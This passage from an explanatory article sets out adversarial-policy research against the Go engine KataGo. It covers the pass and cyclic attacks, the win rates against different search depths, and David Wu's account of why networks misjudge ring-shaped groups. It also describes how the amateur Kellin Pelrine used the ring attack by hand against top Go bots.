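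Adam Gleave, one of the paper's two lead authors, answered that KataGo's territory in these games was not pass-alive. It was safe as long as KataGo defended sensibly, but an opponent with unlimited free moves could have captured all the stones around it. KataGo would therefore have lost the games under its training rules as well. Pelrine accepted this and concluded that the result was probably more than an exploit of the rules, since KataGo did not seem to evaluate pass-alive territory properly. He had also noticed positions in the games where two moves in a row could change a group's status, in shapes that could easily occur in real play. He later joined the project as its Go expert.

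That answered the claim that the researchers had changed the rules on KataGo, but players could still doubt whether the failure was important. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that such positions are probably rare in self-play, so the network had few chances to learn from them, and that the search is there to correct the network's mistakes. Training KataGo to recognize every artificial case might make it weaker elsewhere. One of the researchers replied that KataGo trains its network to imitate the results of its search, so if the search finds that passing loses and the network does not, the training has failed to teach the network something it was supposed to learn. Both points fit the evidence, since the network had a real defect but it had no practical effect when the engine ran at normal settings.

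Wu called the research good and interesting overall but criticized how the first version of the paper presented KataGo's strength. That version reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo with 64 visits and called this level near-superhuman. Wu said that 64 visits might be nearly superhuman in familiar positions, but that KataGo would probably need more in positions so unlike its training games. He added that engines in serious matches typically use millions or tens of millions of visits per move. The researchers later repeated their tests with settings closer to normal match play, and in those tests the attack stopped working at 32 visits.

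### Blocking the pass and attacking again

To block the pass-adversary, Wang and colleagues modified KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. They also prevented it from playing inside that territory, because otherwise it might have filled in its own eyes before it was allowed to pass. KataGo's code already included a function that identifies pass-alive territory, so the change was simple. The pass-adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games against the modified engine.

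This pass-alive defense hardly affected KataGo's ordinary strength. Against the original, the defended version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits, a deficit of about 30 Elo points. It was less pleasant to play against because it kept playing long after a game was decided. The defense also introduced a weakness in seki, where the correct move is often to pass. If the defended version has no other useful moves left, it has to fill a shared liberty and lose its stones. In one example, the original passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the defended version plays into the seki and loses by 25.5.

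The researchers discovered this flaw when they trained an adversary that started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights. It beat the defended KataGo by repeatedly setting up such sekis, but lost to KataGo without the defense. Any new attack on the defended version therefore also had to be tested on the undefended one, to make sure it didn't depend on the defense.

They repeated the process from random weights, with the defense switched on for every victim in the curriculum. This produced the cyclic-adversary, which wins by surrounding and capturing a ring-shaped group. After around 220 million training steps, it was consistently beating the strongest network playing without search, but usually by capturing a large group that was short of liberties and not necessarily ring-shaped. This earlier attack almost never worked against an opponent using 4,096 visits. By about 270 million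 steps the adversary was mostly using rings, and as it approached 500 million it began to beat opponents that searched deeply. Training ended at 545 million steps.

The full run used 2,223.2 V100 GPU-days, or 14.0% of the estimated compute used to train KataGo. The adversary played only about a million games, less than 2% of the 56.6 million used to train KataGo's network. The games took so much compute because the victim searched heavily in the later stages of the run. With 4.7% of KataGo's compute, the adversary was already winning 64.6% of games against the defended engine at 4,096 visits, a moderate amount of search, and with 7.6% it was winning 94%. The remaining compute, nearly half of the run's total, went largely into training against deeper search and raised the win rate at 4,096 visits by less than two percentage points.

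### How often the cyclic-adversary wins

The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for the finished adversary, which used 600 visits per move throughout. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, calculated here from the number of games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Pass defense | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | on | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
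| No search | off | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | on | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
| 4,096 | off | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| 1,000,000 | off | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | off | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The attack also works against KataGo without the defense, so it does not depend on the patch. The complaint about scoring no longer holds either, because many of the games against the defended engine continued until the status of every point was settled, and the adversary won them by capturing stones. A participant in the LessWrong discussion who looked at the new games agreed that KataGo had made a very serious blunder that no longer involved a technicality.

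The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a clearly superhuman setting. If each side played Black equally often, KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.95. The corresponding lower bound for Timbers and colleagues' AlphaZero replica at 800 visits was 0.3.

The samples at the two highest settings are small because the games take so long: at ten million visits, a single move can take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. Fifty games are still enough to establish that the adversary wins more often than it loses, since both intervals lie entirely above 50%. They also show that a million visits helps KataGo, because the interval at that setting lies entirely below the one for the undefended engine at 4,096 visits. They do not show that ten million visits helps more than one million, because the difference is only five games out of fifty, which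 could easily be due to chance. The adversary's true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from a little under 60% to a little over 80%.

The ten-million-visit setting may also sound slightly stronger than it was. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers ran 1,024 parts of the search in parallel, compared with 10 at a million visits. For a given number of visits, more parallel searching tends to weaken an engine, because each part begins before the others' results are available. Ten million visits was still more than a hundred times the search that ELF OpenGo had used to beat professionals.

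The games were rarely close. Of the eight games at ten million visits on FAR AI's website, the adversary won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It normally gives up most of the board to set up the capture, so it has almost nothing left if the capture fails.

Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own. Further increases brought no improvement and may have made it worse, whereas more search helps an ordinary engine. In some cases, predicting KataGo's replies more accurately was more useful. In another set of 50 games, against KataGo with a million visits, the adversary lost nine, and Pelrine found that in five of those it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. The researchers gave it these five positions again with the recursive search. It found a winning move in two of them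 when it simulated 10 visits for KataGo, in three with 100 visits, and in all five with 100,000.

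## How the cyclic attack works and why KataGo misses it

In the cyclic attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small enemy group, while more of the adversary's stones close in from outside and cut the ring off from KataGo's other groups. Unless the ring can make two eyes, it has to break out or capture the group inside it. KataGo evaluates the inside group as dead, but David Wu explained in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that it may be alive, or may at least have enough liberties to win a capturing race. In a capturing race, two groups that cannot both live try to capture each other, and in the simplest case the one with more liberties wins.

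If the ring loses the race, all its stones come off the board together. In one game on FAR AI's site, the adversary captured 51 stones and KataGo, playing with ten million visits, captured three. Under area scoring, each captured stone usually moves one point from one player to the other, so capturing 51 stones changes the margin by about 100 points.

### One game in stages

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, drawing on Pelrine's analysis. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the pass defense switched on. The adversary opened so poorly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. That estimate was reasonable, since a human in the same position in a high-level match would also have had a large advantage.

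At move 20, the adversary began to build a small, square-shaped group in one quarter of the board. This group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere the adversary played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, and KataGo came to dominate the rest of the center. Pelrine suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo tends not to answer moves directly where it is already strong, so the adversary can keep adding stones there unopposed.

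The encirclement started at move 74, when the adversary began using its apparently dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left, which looped around the adversary's small group and weren't connected to KataGo's other stones. The loop was still one stone short at the decisive moment, but Pelrine thinks KataGo's network probably treats such a group like a finished ring.

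Move 189 was KataGo's last chance to save the group, and if it had done so it would still have won by a huge margin. Anyone who normally played at KataGo's level would have found the saving moves trivial, and even someone who had been playing for only a few months might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that the group could not be saved. The game continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo never had a chance to recover.

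The researchers also examined ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo at the same setting. In all ten, the adversary had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let KataGo rescue the ring, in some cases because it was simulating a version of KataGo that did not search and so would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. KataGo may have detected the danger, but most of these moves were also ordinary ways to finish off a game with a large lead, so it may have escaped by luck.

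### KataGo's estimate of its chances

In the games it loses, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then KataGo usually has no good move left, because the last chance to save the ring came several moves earlier.

Wang and colleagues measured the error with the same kind of penalty that KataGo's training applies to predictions of the game's result, $\log(1/q)$, where $q$ is the probability given to the actual result. An engine that gives both players an even chance gets a penalty of 0.69, while one that gives itself a 99% chance and then loses gets 4.6. In games that the adversary won against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the average penalty was well above its self-play level for most of the game and came close to that level only about 40 to 50 moves before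 the end. This is consistent with the late collapse, since play often continues long after the capture.

The estimate doesn't always fall in one step. In one randomly chosen game it swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, before settling on a loss. The adversary's own estimate changed much more slowly in these games and was less confident. When KataGo gives a 99% chance of winning, the game is normally over, but someone using it to review a game can't tell from the number alone whether the position is safe or lost.

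### Moves to capture

Search can correct this error if it follows a line of play past the capture of the ring, because the network then evaluates a board without the ring. The search depth required depends on how many moves separate the losing move from the capture.

Wang and colleagues call this gap "moves to capture". They find the last turn on which KataGo could still have won and count the moves from there to the fastest possible capture of the ring. The count includes delaying moves that KataGo played, because they may have taken up search effort, but leaves out ones that KataGo could have played and did not.

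They sampled 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo with 1,600 visits and 25 wins against KataGo with ten million. The gap averaged 6.36 moves at the lower setting (standard deviation 2.87) and 8.36 at the higher one (standard deviation 2.69). If the two kinds of game did not really differ, a difference this large would appear in samples of this size only about 1.4% of the time. The shortest gap was three moves at the lower setting, which occurred in six games, and five moves at the higher one. Pelrine also found the positions from the high-search games more complex, with more possible moves to consider.

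The gap may be longer because the finished adversary had trained against far deeper search and learned to set traps that take longer to close. The wins at 1,600 visits came from an older version, which had trained only against opponents with up to 256 visits. Selection probably contributes too, since KataGo with ten million visits would tend to escape the shorter traps, leaving only longer ones among its losses. Wang and colleagues consider this effect small because the adversary won about three quarters of the games at ten million visits.

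A few extra moves matter because each one multiplies the number of possible continuations. With three plausible moves per turn, there are 27 sequences of three moves, 729 of six and 6,561 of eight. KataGo does not search them all equally, but in these positions its value head gives little guidance towards the right one, because it rates KataGo as winning after nearly all of the adversary's moves. Until the search happens to reach the capture, it relies mostly on the policy head's probabilities. Even then, the estimate barely changes at first because it is an average over all visits. If 990 visits return a 99% chance of winning and ten return a certain loss, the estimate is still 98%.

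### How much search one position needs

KataGo's better results with more search could have several causes besides better judgment. The adversary predicts a searching opponent less accurately, and its training had not prepared it for very deep search. KataGo might also form fewer rings. To isolate the effect of judgment, Wang and colleagues tested individual positions. Pelrine chose ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to the older adversary, and he found KataGo's last chance to win in each. He picked positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear, then had KataGo choose again with more visits.

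They ran the same test on the six positions where the gap was only three moves. Some moves in the first set were inconclusive, usually because they made a threat that the opponent had to answer, which postponed the decision.

| Visits | Ten selected positions: correct | Inconclusive | Wrong | Six positions with a three-move gap: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
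| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

More search improves KataGo's judgment in these positions, but even short traps require a lot of it. At 5,000 visits, KataGo failed in all six positions where the decisive mistake came only three moves before the capture. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of the ten selected positions. It still failed in one of the three-move positions, which it solved at 2.5 million visits but not at one million. The length of the sequence cannot be the whole difficulty, because an engine that gave the right moves a reasonable probability would follow three moves almost at once.

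The finished adversary produced positions that were harder for KataGo to solve. Wang and colleagues randomly chose five games that the adversary had won against KataGo with a million visits. In each game, they went back to the last turn on which KataGo could have won and gave KataGo one billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five. They estimate that a billion visits is about a hundred times the search that engines use in typical tournaments against one another.

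All five positions came from games that KataGo had already lost, so they overstate how often a billion visits would fail against the attack in general. They do show that KataGo misses some traps at any search setting practical for a player reviewing a game at home, although unlimited search would in principle find the right move in every position.

### How the adversary arrived at rings

To see how the strategy developed, Pelrine looked at games from about ten points in the adversary's training. At each point, he looked at five games against each of four versions of KataGo. Early on, the adversary beat only an early KataGo checkpoint without search, and Pelrine found no consistent plan in its wins. The traps played out quickly and mainly suggested that the checkpoint had trouble judging liberties in many kinds of position.

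By about 220 million training steps, the adversary was giving up most of the board so that KataGo would build one very large group with few liberties. Around that group, the adversary created many ko shapes and left many of its own single stones in atari. The game often ended when KataGo connected two groups by filling one of the large group's last two liberties, which let the adversary capture everything on its next move. Until then, KataGo could usually have saved the group, or at least its most important part.

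This plan worked less well against the early checkpoint, whose results improved as the adversary's attack developed. When far ahead, this weaker network made more defensive moves, including captures of stones in atari, even where other moves were worth more points. Some of these moves happened to save the large group, but Pelrine does not think the network judged the positions better. Human beginners often play similarly because they cannot tell whether a defense is necessary. Later networks had learned not to waste moves this way, which normally makes an engine stronger but here left the large group exposed.

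Pelrine also suggests that the rings the adversary adopted at around 270 million steps were at first of little use against an engine that searched because the traps closed too quickly. Successful attacks on KataGo with 4,096 visits seemed to need a gap of at least three moves, but many of the adversary's traps still had a shorter one, often because of kos and stones in atari left over from the earlier plan. As training approached 500 million steps, the adversary made rings with longer gaps and succeeded against deeper search.

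The attack at 220 million steps exploited large groups that were mostly not rings, so KataGo's network has trouble with other large groups too. The adversary came to rely mainly on rings because KataGo could still misjudge them after several moves of search.

### David Wu's explanation

Wu had noticed that engines misjudged ring-shaped groups before anyone trained a program to exploit the mistake. After news coverage of the first attack, a thread titled *Ars Technica article about go* began on the forum Life in 19x19. It quotes a post in which Wu mentions tests from a couple of years earlier, where two other engines, ELF and Leela Zero, had a lot of trouble with these groups. According to Wu, the adversary was the first program built to try to create such groups.

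Wu's explanation begins with KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches. Information about a distant stone has to travel one step at a time through many layers, which Wu compared to a game of telephone. Global pooling does not solve this problem, because averages and maxima over the whole board do not show which stones belong to which group.

Wu suggests that training finds a simple way to count a group's liberties under these conditions. Each layer passes a running total from stone to stone along the group, and each stone adds the liberties next to it. Leaving out branches and liberties that several stones share, one can write the total that reaches stone $i$ from one direction as

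$$m_i(t) = \ell_i + m_{i-1}(t-1)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties next to stone $i$ and $t$ is the number of layers so far, starting from a total of zero. If the stones form a line, the total stops growing once it includes the stone at the far end. The method also works for a group with branches. In a ring there is no far end, so the total keeps going round. In a ring of 24 stones with six liberties, it reaches six after 24 layers and twelve after 48. The network has then counted every liberty twice.

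A small capturing race shows how such an error could produce the late collapse in KataGo's estimate. Suppose the group inside the ring has five liberties, the two groups have no eyes and share no liberties, and it is KataGo's turn. KataGo wins the race if the ring has at least five liberties and loses if it has four or fewer. If KataGo doubles the ring's count, four liberties become eight and three become six, so the position looks safe when KataGo has already lost. The doubled count falls below the inner group's five only when the ring is down to two liberties.

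Wu believes that the network counts eyes in much the same way. A network that counted one eye twice would evaluate the group as permanently alive, whatever surrounded it.

In a LessWrong discussion, one participant doubted that this fully explained the failures, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that KataGo's success on those problems supported his view, because the failures appeared specifically when there was a large ring. He had edited many of the positions KataGo misjudged so that KataGo's group still surrounded the inner stones but no longer connected back to itself. Two of its stones touched only diagonally, and enemy stones occupied the other diagonal, which broke the ring without letting the inner group out. This removed the misjudgment, whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or between the two groups.

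Wu also explained why training had not removed the error. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, occur constantly, and the network needs only a few layers to recognize them. By his estimate, large rings that are not safe for some other reason occur in less than 0.1% of natural games. In some of these the group is alive anyway, so a wrong count still leads to the right evaluation. A method that also handled large rings correctly would use more of the network's capacity and almost never improve its predictions. After more games with rings were added to KataGo's training, its evaluations of many such positions changed sharply within two months. Wu took this as further evidence that they had been too rare.

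He said he was more than 70% confident that this was roughly right, or at least that the combination of a convolutional network and scarce data was the main reason. In the later interview with Go Magic, he was more cautious, saying that people were "not entirely sure why" networks make this kind of mistake.

In that interview he also gave a second example of a rule that fails on rings. Players distinguish real eyes from false ones, which look like eyes but can't keep a group alive because the opponent can cut off some of the surrounding stones. A rough test for an eye away from the edge is to check the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent controls at least two of them, the eye is usually false. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a group has two eyes that fail this test but survives because its stones also connect the long way around the ring. People find this confusing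 at first too, but usually understand it quickly once it's explained.

This example does not explain the attack by itself, because it involves the opposite mistake. A network that applied the rule too strictly would call a living ring dead, whereas KataGo loses by treating a doomed ring as safe. Counting the same eyes or liberties repeatedly explains KataGo's mistake. Still, both errors could exist in the same network, and both would persist because self-play rarely produces the positions that expose them.

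Another difficulty for the account is that KataGo's input already gives the network any liberty count up to three. In the race above, these counts would come too late to help, since KataGo has already lost when the ring has four liberties. The attack at 220 million steps is harder to explain this way, because KataGo without search often lost by filling one of its last two liberties, when its input contained the exact count. Having the exact count is therefore not enough for the network to predict what its own next move will do to the group.

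### Positions that differ by a stone or two

Wang and colleagues tested the role of the ring with pairs of positions that were as similar as possible. They built the first pair by hand, so that swapping the colors of two adjacent stones completed or broke the ring without changing the score, the liberty counts, the best next moves or which groups would live. The second pair came from a game one of the researchers had played against KataGo. For this pair they changed the color of one stone, which altered the score by at most one point and did not affect who was winning.

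Many KataGo checkpoints evaluated the two versions of each position very differently. Nothing important to the game had changed, so the difference must come from how the network handles the ring, or from something else in the stones' arrangement that changed with it. Wu's edited positions also point to the ring. Together, the two sets of experiments are good evidence that closing the ring causes the misjudgment, because the researchers deliberately changed the ring instead of just observing that rings and mistakes occurred together.

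The paired positions do not show which calculation goes wrong. Repeated counting would produce this result, but so would a network that had learned to treat any large closed loop as safe without counting. The game with the stone missing from the ring also shows that the network does not require all the stones in a ring to touch. It may respond to groups that are connected in practice, as human players do, but the paired positions do not show how it decides this.

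### What changes inside the network

The researchers also looked at the network's activations, the numbers each layer calculates on the way to the output. Each of a layer's 256 channels is a 19-by-19 grid with one number for every point on the board. The researchers ran the networks on positions without search and compared the grids from different networks on the same position, and from the same network on an intact and a broken ring.

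The first comparison used nine checkpoints from KataGo's training: the attacked network, four earlier and four later. The two latest had trained on ring positions. On a position with a ring, all nine had similar activations up to about layer 11. The latest checkpoint then began to diverge from the attacked network, markedly from about layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. The checkpoints without the special training differed much less. This suggests that the misjudgment arises in the later half of the network.

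At layer 26, two or three channels stood out because their activations differed over the entire board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the attacked network's activations on intact and broken rings, in both the hand-built pair and the pair from a real game. Breaking the ring therefore changed these channels much as training on rings did.

The researchers used two more pairs as checks. In one, based on a game by the adversary, moving a stone by one space determined whether the ring was complete, but the ring was alive either way. The same channels responded, though more weakly. Wang and colleagues suggest the response was weaker because the group really was safe, so the ring did not have to make it falsely appear safe. In the other pair, the ring was already broken and the researchers changed an irrelevant stone. The channels showed nothing unusual, so they do not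 simply react to any small change on the board.

These results link the channels to rings but don't show that the channels cause the wrong evaluation. The large differences between checkpoints began several layers before layer 26, and Wang and colleagues say the channels may not be the root of the problem, even if they are the part most strongly affected. A direct test would be to replace the activations in these channels with those from the broken-ring position while leaving the ring on the board. If KataGo's evaluation then became accurate, that would show that the mistake passes through the channels. Wang and colleagues propose the channels as a place for such interventions but don't report any.

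The location of the differences fits Wu's account. If the network keeps a running total of liberties, it needs enough layers to carry that total around the ring before it can count the same liberties twice, so the early layers should look normal. Other explanations also predict this, because convolutional networks generally recognize larger shapes in later layers. Confirming the repeated counting would require finding numbers in the network that rise with each lap of the ring.

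That search had made little progress by early 2023. In the LessWrong discussion where Wu set out his account, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's network said she had not examined the attack, and that a group looking into a problem related to liberty counting "didn't get very far".

### The same mistake in other networks

Wu entered test positions into Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, three independent copies of AlphaZero, and found that they all badly misjudged rings. The weakness therefore does not depend on KataGo's own additions, such as its ownership target or built-in liberty counts. However, all four engines use a convolutional network and train by self-play, so either could be responsible. Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

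Tseng, McLean and colleagues found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that a Go engine built on a transformer was also vulnerable. They conclude that convolution is not the cause and name self-play training as a likely remaining candidate. Self-play gives an engine little incentive to explore unusual positions, because its opponent has the same strength and habits. The engine can therefore learn a way of judging groups that works in all its training games but fails on rings. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out a more general fault in deep learning.

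The transformer result shows that convolutional networks are not the only ones that make this mistake. Wu could still be right about KataGo, because two kinds of network can fail on the same positions through different calculations. The result is also consistent with the second half of his account. The transformer also learned from self-play, and if rings were just as rare in its games, its training would have done equally little to teach it a method that worked for them.

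Group size may be a separate source of difficulty. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which tests a Go program based on a language model, reports that the program recognized atari less accurately for larger groups. The paper suggests that the program may have trouble identifying large connected groups and tracking their liberties. The parallel with KataGo is loose, because a language model works very differently and the test did not isolate rings. The finding is closer to the adversary's attack at 220 million steps, which exploited large groups of any shape, than to the rings the adversary used later.

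## Human players using the attack, and what "superhuman" means

Unlike a human player, the adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict each reply, and it had practiced on about a million games. Kellin Pelrine, the Go player who had criticized the pass attack before he joined the project, studied records of the adversary's games and then played the cyclic attack without computer help.

### Pelrine's games

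His main opponent was JBXKata005, a bot that runs a custom version of KataGo on the online server KGS and has no connection with the researchers. It was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest bot on the server at the time. Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games under the server's normal conditions for human players. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, the attack also worked in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win even after he captured the ring. Fifteen games are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for his true win rate runs from 68% to nearly 100%. Even 68% would be extraordinary, since the best human players almost never beat a top engine.

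Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. A professional given nine stones would find it almost impossible to lose.

Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each using 100,000 visits per move. That is a hundredth of the search in the adversary's longest games, but nearly 800 times the 128 visits at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo passes the best human. In this game, KataGo used a new network that David Wu had trained for a tournament, and FAR AI expects it to be at least as strong as the one the adversary attacked. FAR AI presents the two wins as examples and gives no overall record at 100,000 visits. Against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, Pelrine won six of nine games, but nine games are too few to show that he would win more often than he lost.

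### A strong amateur

Pelrine is a strong amateur. Paul Barchilon reported in the American Go E-Journal that Pelrine, listed as 6 dan, won all four of his games at a Colorado state tournament. The American Go Association's top amateur rank is 7 dan, according to the American Go E-Journal (2018). The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023) compares his level to an international master's in chess.

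Pelrine's wins became public in February 2023 through the Financial Times. The opening of its story, which the American Go E-Journal reprinted, correctly described him as one level below the top amateur ranking. Choi, in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, misreported this as second place among all American amateurs. The Financial Times also called the flaw "previously unknown", although Wu had noticed years earlier that engines misjudged rings, but nobody had used the flaw to win games before the adversary did.

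Pelrine received no orders from a computer during play. He had to recognize a general plan in the adversary's games and adapt it to positions that the adversary had never reached. Some of the coverage made his part sound more mechanical than that. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* joked that people might have a chance against machines if they closely obeyed other machines' orders.

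Pelrine told the Financial Times that the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, and that an intermediate player could use it (*Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI*). According to the LessWrong post, its readers probably could not do it. An experienced Go player who had watched others try commented in a discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), FAR AI's summary of the research. He found that most people used the attack much less reliably than the adversary did, because they had not practiced keeping a particular bot from disrupting it by accident. An intermediate player may be able to learn the method without matching Pelrine's win rate.

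### Playing the attack by hand

Wang and colleagues describe Pelrine's procedure in three steps:

1. Build a small group and let or lure the engine into surrounding it, so that the engine's stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring from outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the engine detects the danger and defends.

During all three steps, the player also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. Pelrine failed to do this in his one loss to JBXKata005.

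In the game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine played White and had placed his inner group near the top right by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the surrounding stones so that KataGo's best move was to fill the remaining gap in its ring around that group. KataGo did so, as a stronger engine would have. Pelrine's stones enclosed the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when none of its stones in that area could escape.

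The plan involves some risk. At one point against Leela Zero, Pelrine passed up a safe connecting move to continue the encirclement. Even after he completed it, at move 156, Leela Zero could have saved the ring by capturing one of the groups around it. It did not, and resigned at move 199.

Giving the bot nine handicap stones made the first step harder, because its stones surrounded the inner group from the start. When Pelrine completed his encirclement at move 141, the encirclement had so many defects that JBXKata005 could easily have made its ring live or captured some of the key stones outside. A competent human opponent would have punished these defects immediately, but the bot found none of the defenses and resigned at move 227.

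The LessWrong post gives a similar recipe and adds advice on the capturing race. The inner group should have just enough room to make two eyes, while the outer stones need only keep the ring from breaking out. Once the player starts filling the ring's liberties, the race may look hopeless by an ordinary count, but the player should continue because the engine will often make small, unhurried moves elsewhere. The player must answer some of its threats but can ignore many others.

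This advice reverses normal habits, since a player who starts a losing race against a strong human can expect to lose it. The plan depends on the opponent failing to defend for many moves in a row, and Pelrine had learned from the adversary's games that KataGo would do this.

### Other engines

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary against two engines it had never played, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. They did not retrain it, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies, which often differed from those of the new opponents. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. At these settings, both engines won most of their games against KataGo with 128 visits, so they were probably superhuman by ordinary standards.

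The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). These results show that both engines are vulnerable, but not that either is more vulnerable than the other, because the 95% intervals overlap (about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and about 1% to 8% for ELF). In a comment on the LessWrong post, Tony Wang, the other lead author of the paper, pointed out that the adversary's wins came from the cyclic attack. He also calculated that a player who scored 3.5% against the world's top-ranked professional would have a rating of about 3250 and rank in the world's top 250.

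These scores are far below the 97.3% that the adversary achieved against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although all these engines misjudge rings in much the same way. The experienced player in the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* suggested a reason. For most of the game, the adversary is losing and the victim has many moves that would win easily. Different engines choose different moves, and some of these happen to spoil the attack even when the engine doesn't detect the threat. The adversary had learned which moves KataGo would make, so its setup could work against KataGo even though many other moves would have refuted it.

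He also noticed that the adversary often blundered, sometimes several times, between reaching a winning position and capturing the ring. KataGo rarely took advantage of these mistakes, so the adversary never learned to avoid them. Human attackers, by contrast, almost always removed every chance for the engine to recover once they were winning, which should make their version of the attack work better against unfamiliar engines.

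Wang and colleagues report that other people have independently used the attack against KataGo, and also against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese engine. They give no win rates for these games, so it is unclear how reliable the attack is against each engine. The evidence is weaker for Golaxy, another Chinese program. In his LessWrong comment, Tony Wang cited a video in which Golaxy misjudged test positions with rings, but noted that this does not prove that anyone could reach such a position in a real game.

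The adversary's results also varied among versions of KataGo. A version of the attack that worked against the newest network also worked well against one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a very early one. The pass-adversary was even more specialized. As it trained further against the newest network, its win rate against the quarter-way network fell to around 22%, although that network was weaker than the newest one.

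### An attacker that loses to beginners

Tony Wang, a Go novice, beat the cyclic-adversary in both games FAR AI published, by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. He beat the pass-adversary by 253.5 and 314.5 points. The researchers also let the public play the cyclic-adversary on KGS for a month. It played over 2,300 games and finished at a rank of around 17 kyu, 22 ranks below 6 dan.

The adversary was at some disadvantage in these games because its search predicted moves as if the human opponent were KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary had also done badly against some versions of KataGo. Its attack needs an opponent who ignores a threatened group for dozens of moves, and even weak human players tend to notice a threat to capture forty of their stones.

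Its results fit no single rating. A score of 97.3% against KataGo corresponds to a lead of

$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{0.973}{0.027} \approx 620$$

Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's Elo rating at 4500 with 512 visits, and it would be higher with the 4,096 visits it used in these games. Based on those games, the adversary's rating would be over 5100, about 1,250 points above the top-ranked human. At that rating, it should lose to the world's best player less than once in a thousand games.

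The adversary's results against ELF OpenGo imply another rating. The researchers put ELF at 4395 with the same amount of search, and the adversary's 3.5% score against it implies a deficit of about 575 points. This would place the adversary at 3820, roughly level with the world's number one, whereas its games on KGS place it at 17 kyu. The calculations are correct, but their results differ because Elo ratings assume that playing strength is transitive, and the adversary violates that assumption.

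The same conflict appears with just three players. Let $R_A$, $R_K$ and $R_N$ be the ratings of the adversary, KataGo and a novice. Whatever the numbers are,

$$(R_A - R_K) + (R_K - R_N) + (R_N - R_A) = 0$$

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats novices, and the novice beats the adversary. To match these results, the adversary's rating would have to be higher than KataGo's, KataGo's higher than the novice's, and the novice's higher than the adversary's. No set of ratings can meet all three conditions, because the results are non-transitive.

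Wang and colleagues also tested simple hand-written strategies. The network from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, playing without search, lost every game to a program that chose its moves at random. It stopped losing with the pass defense on, so the losses apparently depended on early passing and the computer scoring rules. Adding search, even as few as four visits per move, also made the network much harder to exploit.

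A rating summarizes how a player does against a range of opponents, while exploitability depends only on the opponent that does best against it. An engine can therefore have an excellent rating and be almost as exploitable as a program that always loses. Exploitability runs from 0 to 1, and Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games suggest a lower bound of about 0.87 for JBXKata005, if it made no difference who played Black.

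Such a bound is informative only once someone has found a good attacker. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it as a playing partner and for analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness. The weakness was already there during those years, but there was no evidence yet that KataGo was highly exploitable.

The novice's experience also shows why the cyclic attack matters more to players than the pass attack. According to *Champion Model Is No Go*, a summary of the first version of the research, the novice who beat the adversary could not beat KataGo using the adversary's strategy. The pass attack seemed to depend on details that only the adversary program could reproduce. Pelrine could play the cyclic attack because it rests on an idea he could express in ordinary Go terms such as surrounding and capturing.

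### Why self-play did not remove the weakness

In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one of the researchers recalled that about half of the people who commented on the project beforehand thought he was extremely unlikely to find a vulnerability. The other half thought vulnerabilities obviously existed and saw no point in demonstrating one. People on both sides were usually very confident.

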